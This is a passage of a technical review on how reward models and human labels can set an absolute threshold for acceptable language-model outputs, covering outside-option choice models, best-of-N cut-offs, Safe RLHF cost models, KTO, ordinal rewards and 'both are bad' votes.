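However, the comparisons did not establish the threshold for an acceptable paper. Huang and Zhou rescaled the Elo scores so that the worst paper got a 1 and the best got a 10, which put many papers below 6. This worked fairly well because the sample included papers of every quality, but the worst paper in a batch of excellent ones would also have got a 1.

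Huang and Zhou assessed the order separately from the cut-off by moving each method's cut-off until it rejected 59.5% of all 11,513 submissions with scores, the same share as the human scores. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. For single scores, kappa rose from 0.004 to 0.112, slightly above the 0.079 for comparisons. The single scores therefore contained useful information about the order, but their original cut-off was in the wrong place. Correcting it required knowing how many papers people would reject, which a developer with new outputs usually doesn't know. Even after the correction, rejecting every paper would have matched the human verdicts more often than either method did.

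Judges can also agree closely because they make the same mistake. Huang and Zhou cite an analysis of 75,800 reviews for the 2026 conference, which found that AI reviewers agreed with each other too much. When the researchers had a program rewrite 60 papers, mostly changing the style and adding no new experiments, the AI reviewers gave them higher scores.

Developers can also raise agreement by discarding data, without making any judgment more accurate. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, kappa for the annotators' preferences rose from 0.49 to 0.88 after the team removed outlying judgments, pairs on which people disagreed strongly, and pairs with no clear winner. This filtering may give a reward model cleaner examples to learn from. But some of the discarded pairs may have been hard to judge because both answers were close to the line between acceptable and unacceptable, and developers need such answers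 to locate that line.

To test whether ratings or comparisons are valid, a developer needs independent evidence, such as errors that specialists have confirmed. A hospital could mix answers containing known errors with sound ones, then have some doctors rate them singly and others compare them. Both methods would show how often doctors prefer a sound answer to a faulty one. Only the single ratings, with a stated cut-off for sending an answer to patients, would also show how many faulty answers the doctors would send.

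## How can a reward model learn which outputs are acceptable?

Doctors can't check everything a hospital's chatbot writes, so the hospital would like a reward model that has learned which answers they would accept. Ordinary preference data can't teach this, because the Bradley-Terry loss depends only on differences between scores. In *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, Rho and Lee (2025) instead have labellers look at one or more answers to a prompt and either choose one or reject them all. The choice to reject them all serves as the reward model's outside option, which psychologists and market researchers used to find a zero point.

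Rejection has a score of zero, and answer i has a reward Rᵢ. With J answers on offer, the chance that a labeller picks answer i is

P(answer i) = e^(Rᵢ) / (1 + e^(R₁) + … + e^(R_J))

The 1 in the denominator stands for rejection, since e⁰ = 1. Dividing the chance of picking an answer by the chance of rejecting them all leaves e^(Rᵢ), so

Rᵢ = log [ P(answer i) / P(reject all) ]

Suppose 50% of labellers choose the first answer, 30% choose the second and 20% reject both. The first answer has a reward of log(50/20), or 0.92, and the second has log(30/20), or 0.41, so both are above zero. If the shares are instead 5%, 3% and 92%, the rewards fall to −2.91 and −3.42. Ordinary paired comparisons could not distinguish these two cases, because the rewards still differ by 0.51 and the first answer still wins 62.5% of the time among labellers who choose one.

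Most answers in a real dataset get only a few verdicts, so the reward model has to learn from single choices. Its loss for each choice is

loss = log(1 + e^(R₁) + … + e^(R_J)) − R_chosen

where R_chosen is zero if the labeller rejected everything. Under the Bradley-Terry loss, scores of 3 and 1 fit a choice of the first answer exactly as well as scores of −5 and −7. Here the losses are 0.17 and 5.01. If the labeller rejects both answers, they are 3.17 and 0.01. The developer can therefore no longer add a constant to the scores without changing how well they fit.

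Rho and Lee think of the reward as an answer's quality minus the labeller's threshold for that prompt, which they expect to be higher for a factual question than for a creative one. The reward model doesn't have to estimate the threshold, and a cut-off of zero works for all prompts. But if labellers are lenient about hard questions, weaker answers to those questions will also score above zero.

The developer also has to keep rejections in their natural proportion, even if they greatly outnumber the other choices. Rho and Lee show that discarding some shifts the reward's zero point. Discarding half of all rejections raises every reward by log 2, or 0.69, so an answer with a true reward of −0.5 would seem acceptable.

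### Why more attempts can let through more bad answers

If a reward model's zero point separates acceptable answers from unacceptable ones, best-of-N can withhold its highest-scoring answer when that score is negative. However, reward models make errors, and best-of-N tends to select answers whose scores are too high.

Suppose a model's answers to a hard prompt are all unacceptable, and the reward model wrongly gives 5% of them a positive score. The chance of accepting a bad answer is 5% with one attempt, 19% with four, and 81% with 32. On prompts the model can sometimes answer well, more attempts can also produce more good answers, which may outscore the bad ones, so the risk may stop rising. But when good answers are rare, the first few extra attempts mostly add chances to accept a bad one.

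Rho and Lee therefore raise the cut-off as N grows. They collect the scores of many answers to hard prompts and calculate F(r), the share of scores at or below r. If attempts are independent, the best of N answers scores at or below r with probability F(r)^N. The new cut-off, τ, is the one that satisfies

F(τ)^N = F(0)

This makes the best of N answers as likely to fall below the cut-off as a single answer is to fall below zero. In the example, F(0) is 95%. For 32 attempts, F(τ) has to be 99.84%, so only about one answer in 600 may score above the cut-off. In Rho and Lee's experiment, the cut-off was 0.26 for 4 attempts, 0.60 for 16 and 0.75 for 32.

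To find hard prompts, they generated 150 answers to each of 500 candidate prompts and kept those where significantly fewer than 5% of answers scored above zero, which at their chosen significance level means at most one answer in 150. But the reward model itself did the scoring. If it overrates many bad answers to a prompt, that prompt won't count as hard, so the calibration leaves out the cases where the reward model is most misleading.

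Their full method also splits the attempts into batches and stops as soon as the best answer so far is above the cut-off. With a cut-off of zero, best-of-N made 104 false acceptances at N = 1 and 210 at N = 32. Two batches of 16 with raised cut-offs made 63:

| | Best of 32, cut-off of zero | Two batches of 16, raised cut-offs |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable answers that passed | 1,539 | 1,053 |
| Unacceptable answers that passed | 210 | 63 |
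| Unacceptable answers that failed | 177 | 336 |
| Acceptable answers that failed | 74 | 548 |

Rho and Lee say they used 1,000 prompts, but each column adds up to 2,000, so the proportions are more informative than the counts. The share of unacceptable answers among those that passed fell from 12% to 6%, but 62% of the answers that failed were acceptable. A hospital with plenty of nurses might accept that trade-off, but a company that sends every failed answer to an overworked support team might not.

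The comparison doesn't show how much the batches contributed, because the cut-off changed as well. A single batch of 32 with a cut-off of 0.75 might have done about as well. Batches more clearly improve speed. With a cut-off of zero, stopping early reduced the average time from 8.0 to 6.2 seconds, with 225 false acceptances.

The experiment used simulated labellers instead of people. A small language model continued film reviews from their opening words, and a sentiment classifier scored each continuation from −1 (negative) to 1 (positive), with anything above zero counting as acceptable. To simulate each judgment, Rho and Lee added random noise to the scores of two continuations and to the zero that stood for rejecting both, then recorded the option with the highest result. The noise had the same Gumbel distribution that their reward model assumes, so the experiment shows that the method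 can work if labellers' choices fit that model exactly. The threshold was also zero for every prompt, so the experiment didn't test whether the reward model can learn different thresholds for different prompts.

### Is rejecting eight answers like rejecting one?

A developer could test the choice model's predictions on people. Labellers who see a single answer with a reward of −1 should accept it 27% of the time, because e⁻¹/(1 + e⁻¹) is 0.27. If they see eight such answers, they should accept one of them 75% of the time, because 8e⁻¹/(1 + 8e⁻¹) is 0.75.

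The prediction follows from the assumption that each answer receives its own independent noise, so each of eight answers has a separate chance of being accepted. This assumption is plausible for eight different jokes, since a person who dislikes most of them may still laugh at one. But if eight answers all recommend 10 grams of paracetamol, the assumption is implausible, because a pharmacist who rejects one will reject them all.

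Economists call this assumption the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Rho and Lee acknowledge that their model depends on it. They consider it tolerable for answers to a single prompt, though they say closely related options would need a more complex noise model. But a language model's answers to the same prompt often share the same mistake.

An answer's reward can fall just because a similar answer is shown with it. Suppose two answers are nearly identical, and the same 60% of labellers would accept either one. If only one is shown, its reward is log(60/40), or 0.41. If both are shown, each gets 30% of the choices and 40% of labellers reject both, so each has a reward of log(30/40), or −0.29. Each answer now seems unacceptable, although the same labellers would still accept it. In a set of eight such answers, each would have a reward of −1.67.

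A developer can check for this by showing some answers both alone and in sets. If the rewards differ, it would be safer to ask labellers for a separate verdict on each answer as well as a preference.

### Tying the sign of a score to safety labels

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) collected both absolute and relative judgments in *Safe RLHF*. Crowdworkers labelled each answer safe or unsafe, counting it as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. They then ranked the answers to each prompt twice, once for harmlessness and once for helpfulness. Separating the two questions seems to have made them easier. Crowdworkers agreed on 66.5% of safety judgments and 69% of helpfulness judgments, compared with 61.7% when they gave a single preference covering both.

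The helpfulness rankings trained an ordinary reward model. The harmlessness rankings and the labels trained a cost model, which gives more harmful answers a higher score, C. Its loss for a pair is

loss = −log σ(C_worse − C_better) − log σ(s_worse · C_worse) − log σ(s_better · C_better)

Here σ(z) is 1/(1 + e^−z), and s is +1 for an unsafe answer and −1 for a safe one. The first term is the Bradley-Terry loss. The other two push the scores of unsafe answers above zero and those of safe answers below it. Dai and colleagues interpret these two terms as comparisons with an imaginary answer on the line between safe and unsafe.

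Suppose two answers recommend 20 and 10 grams of paracetamol, and both are labelled unsafe. Costs of 1 and −1 put them in the right order, but the loss is 1.75 because the second cost has the wrong sign. Costs of 4 and 2 differ by the same amount, but both have the right sign, so the loss is only 0.27. The model can therefore learn that 10 grams is less harmful than 20 without learning that 10 grams is safe.

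In tests on data from all three rounds of the project, a cost model matched the crowdworkers' safety labels on 86% of answers and ranked 70% of pairs correctly. Agreement with the safety labels was 96% in the first round but about 85% in the later rounds, after researchers added prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. The line between safe and unsafe answers may be harder to learn on such prompts.

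Dai and colleagues used the cost model to train a chatbot to be as helpful as possible while keeping its average cost below a limit. Crowdworkers judged 53% of the original model's answers harmful, but only 2.5% after three rounds of training. A limit on the average doesn't protect every user, because harmless answers can offset a harmful one. For example, nine answers with a cost of −1 and one with a cost of 9 average zero. Dai and colleagues chose the average because it is hard to guarantee that every possible answer is safe. A hospital that checks each answer before sending it could apply the limit to individual answers instead.

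Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, argue that rankings can outweigh the labels. Five safe answers have five labels but form ten pairs, and in each pair the ranking term pushes one safe answer toward the unsafe side. That count assumes the loss uses each label once. The loss that Dai and colleagues published has two label terms for each pair, so five answers give 20 label terms and ten ranking terms. The labels should therefore carry more weight than Pandit and colleagues suggest.

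In one example from Pandit and colleagues, the Safe RLHF cost model scored a reply as unsafe although it only said that a lock can't realistically be opened without a lockpick and advised calling a locksmith. They blame the model's sensitivity to words such as "lock picking" and propose a classifier trained only on safe and unsafe labels. The classifier agreed with human labels about 92% of the time. Under those labels, any information useful to a criminal counts as unsafe, whatever the user's intentions.

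Dai and colleagues had also tried a plain safety classifier, and found it much less effective than their cost model at making a chatbot harmless. The two results are hard to compare because the data, models and definitions of safety differ. The results may also reflect different uses. A classifier is enough to decide whether to send an answer, but training may require knowing which of two unsafe answers is worse, so that the model can improve before it produces any safe ones.

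Without harmfulness labels, a cost model cannot learn where the line between harmful and harmless answers falls. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) builds on Safe RLHF and counts answers as harmful if their cost is above zero, but it describes its cost model as using the Bradley-Terry loss without additional terms. If the omitted terms include those for the labels, zero is as arbitrary as in any other Bradley-Terry model, and a guarantee that costs stay below it is little evidence that the answers are harmless.

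Acceptability also involves more than safety. A refusal can be safe but useless to the patient, and the helpfulness scores in Safe RLHF have no zero point that separates helpful answers from unhelpful ones. But the same loss would work with other labels, such as whether a doctor would send the answer unedited.

### Learning from single good or bad labels

Some methods use no comparisons. *KTO* (2024) introduced Kahneman-Tversky optimization, which trains a language model directly on answers that people have marked as good or bad. These labels are cheaper and more plentiful than preferences, since a user can give one by clicking thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The method borrows from prospect theory, in which people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point.

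As in DPO, an answer's score, r, measures how much more likely the answer has become during training. The value of a good answer is λ_D · σ(β(r − z₀)), and the value of a bad one is λ_U · σ(β(z₀ − r)). Training increases these values by raising r for good answers and lowering it for bad ones. The reference point z₀ is an estimate of how far the model has drifted on average, and the weights λ_D and λ_U set how much good and bad labels count.

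The zero of this scale, at z₀, isn't an acceptability threshold. *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025) explains that the method rewards a model for making good answers more likely than they were under the reference model. An answer's score therefore depends on how likely the reference model was to give it. The probabilities must also add up to 1, so a model can't make every possible answer less likely. Even if none of its possible answers is acceptable, some will still score at or above the average drift, so a hospital couldn't use the score to decide when to send nothing.

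The labels have no such limit, and a developer could use them to train a separate classifier that can reject every output. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) shows that for a simple classifier, the KTO objective becomes a variant of logistic regression, the standard way to predict a yes-or-no label. The weights still affect the classifier's threshold. If good labels count twice as much as bad ones, an answer that only a third of people call good will fall exactly on it. *SLIME* (2026) describes the weights as a way to handle data with far more labels of one kind. This is reasonable for training, but it moves the threshold, as discarding rejections did for Rho and Lee.

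In an important test, KTO did as well as DPO or better, but the data were preference pairs split into single labels, "good" for the chosen answer and "bad" for the rejected one. That rule would label the 10-gram paracetamol answer "good". The result shows that the training method works well, but not that the model learned which answers people would accept.

### Ordered levels of quality

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) combines comparisons with coarse ratings. Its reward model gives each answer a probability for every whole-number score from 1 to 9. The chance that one answer beats another is the chance that its score is higher. If answer A has a 60% chance of an 8 and a 40% chance of a 6, and answer B is equally likely to get a 7 or a 5, A wins 80% of the time. To give an answer a single score, the model takes the probability-weighted average of the possible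 scores, as in *TrustJudge*.

Fixing the ends of the scale doesn't by itself give these scores an absolute meaning. If the model learns only from preferences, training pushes the chosen answer toward 9 and the rejected one toward 1, even if both are dangerous. The developer therefore labels some answers as bad, normal or good, and training moves their scores into the ranges 1 to 3, 4 to 6 and 7 to 9, respectively. If both answers in a pair are bad, the better one moves toward 3 and the worse one toward 1. This method sets the score ranges in advance, whereas the method of successive intervals estimates category boundaries from ratings.

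In one test, experts picked 100 clearly good and 100 clearly bad answers. The model trained with quality levels mostly scored the good ones from 7 to 9 and the bad ones from 1 to 3, while a version trained without levels separated the two groups less sharply. This is encouraging, but the test deliberately excluded answers near the threshold, which are harder to judge and for which the threshold matters most.

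A harder test used 500 role-playing questions with five to ten answers each, and about 69% of the answers were bad. The model's top-ranked answer was good for 56% of the questions and at least not bad for 59%, so it was still bad for about 41%. For a Bradley-Terry model trained on the same answers, the top-ranked answer was good for 51% and at least not bad for 54%. Some questions may have had only bad answers, in which case the right response was to withhold them all, but the test measured only which answer ranked first.

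Only some of the data needed levels. Adding an equal amount of ordinary preference data with no levels raised the model's average across four measures from 65.4 to 70.2. The quality of the labels seems to matter more than how much of the data they cover. For general questions, an AI model assigned the levels and people made simple corrections, and the benefits were inconsistent across benchmarks. More careful human labels for role-playing gave consistent gains.

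### Which designs have people tested?

*Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022) describes Sparrow, an earlier chatbot from DeepMind whose human raters had an outside option. They compared up to five possible replies and could mark all of them as bad. When they did, the training loss treated an imaginary "phantom" reply with a score of zero as the winner.

But the loss included the phantom only when the rater rejected all the replies. When a rater chose a reply, the loss didn't use the fact that the rater had also preferred it to rejecting them all. Another term in the loss pulled the scores in each comparison toward a total of zero, so zero stood for an average reply as well as for the phantom. These two meanings conflict if most replies are acceptable. Sparrow used the scores to choose the best of eight replies, and its formula compared each score with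 the average rather than with the phantom's score of zero.

Each comparison also included a reply from an unrelated conversation, to teach the reward model to penalise irrelevance. Such replies are about equally useless for any prompt, so they may also have given the scores for different prompts a shared low point. That would make scores easier to compare across prompts, but it wouldn't show how good a reply must be to be acceptable.

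The table compares the designs by who supplied the absolute labels and what the tests covered:

| Design | Source of absolute labels | Prompts | Test of the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside option (Rho and Lee) | Sentiment classifier plus noise | Openings of film reviews | False acceptances fell from 210 to 63 |
| Phantom reply (Sparrow) | Human raters | Open-ended conversation | Scores chose between replies but didn't withhold them |
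| Cost model (Dai and colleagues) | Crowdworkers | Harmful and ordinary requests | Matched 86% of safety labels |
| Single labels (*KTO*) | Preference pairs, split up | Prompts from preference data | Tested as a training method, not as a line |
| Ordered levels | AI labels with human corrections; people for role-playing | General questions and role-playing | Separated clear cases; favourite answer bad 41% of the time |

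The cost model has the strongest evidence, since it learned a single threshold from people's verdicts and matched most of their labels across many kinds of request. But that threshold separates safe answers from harmful ones. The outside option is in principle the best fit for the broader question of whether an answer is good enough to use, but it has the least evidence from people.

### Rejections that developers already collect

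Some of the missing human data already exist. For *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang and colleagues let annotators answer "neither response is valid" when both responses were so bad that choosing between them was pointless. Otherwise, annotators had to pick a winner. The team excluded the "neither" verdicts because it wanted reliable preferences.

Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) used the same label in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, a larger dataset of more than 40,000 pairs. Three to five annotators judged each pair, and the team removed it if even one of them chose "neither". If each of five annotators had an independent 10% chance of rejecting a pair, this rule would remove 41% of such pairs, even though usually no more than one annotator would reject them. The rule makes sense for learning which answer is better, but it discards the clearest evidence of unacceptable answers, along with many borderline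 cases.

Other projects lose this information by counting "both are bad" votes as ties. In *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) recorded each vote from Chatbot Arena and two related collections as a win, a loss or a draw, so a draw between two excellent answers looks the same as a draw between two useless ones. They found that ratings predicted later votes 0.5 to 3% better, depending on the rating system, when draws didn't affect the ratings. Draws were also more common on very easy questions, which suggests that they often reflect the question more than the models. These findings are a good reason to ignore draws when ranking models, but a "both are bad" vote still shows that neither answer was good enough.

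Chatbot Arena's separate "both are bad" votes are probably the largest public record of such verdicts, and they cover a wide variety of prompts. They would suit the outside-option model, except that voters' standards rose. Chen and colleagues found that, for all 14 pairs of unchanged models that people judged often in both 2023 and 2024, the share of "both are bad" votes rose, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. In Rho and Lee's model, if ties count as acceptance, a change of that size lowers every reward by 0.5, so an answer with a reward of 0.3 in 2023 would have had a reward of −0.2 in 2024.

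The same voters became harsher over time, so keeping the same raters wouldn't have prevented the shift. Newcomers in 2024 were also harsher from their first recorded vote than newcomers in 2023. A reward model trained on votes from both years would learn a threshold for acceptability between the two years' standards, at a point that depends on how many votes came from each year.

However, the change was similar for different models, so a developer can correct for it. For each of 18 frequently judged models, Chen and colleagues estimated the monthly change in strictness from votes that didn't involve that model, then subtracted it. This reduced the average rise in "both are bad" votes from 1.40 to 0.19 percentage points a month. A developer could do the same with rejections in training data by recording the date of each vote and mixing in fixed pairs of answers. The reward model could then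 learn the standard of a chosen month, such as the latest one.
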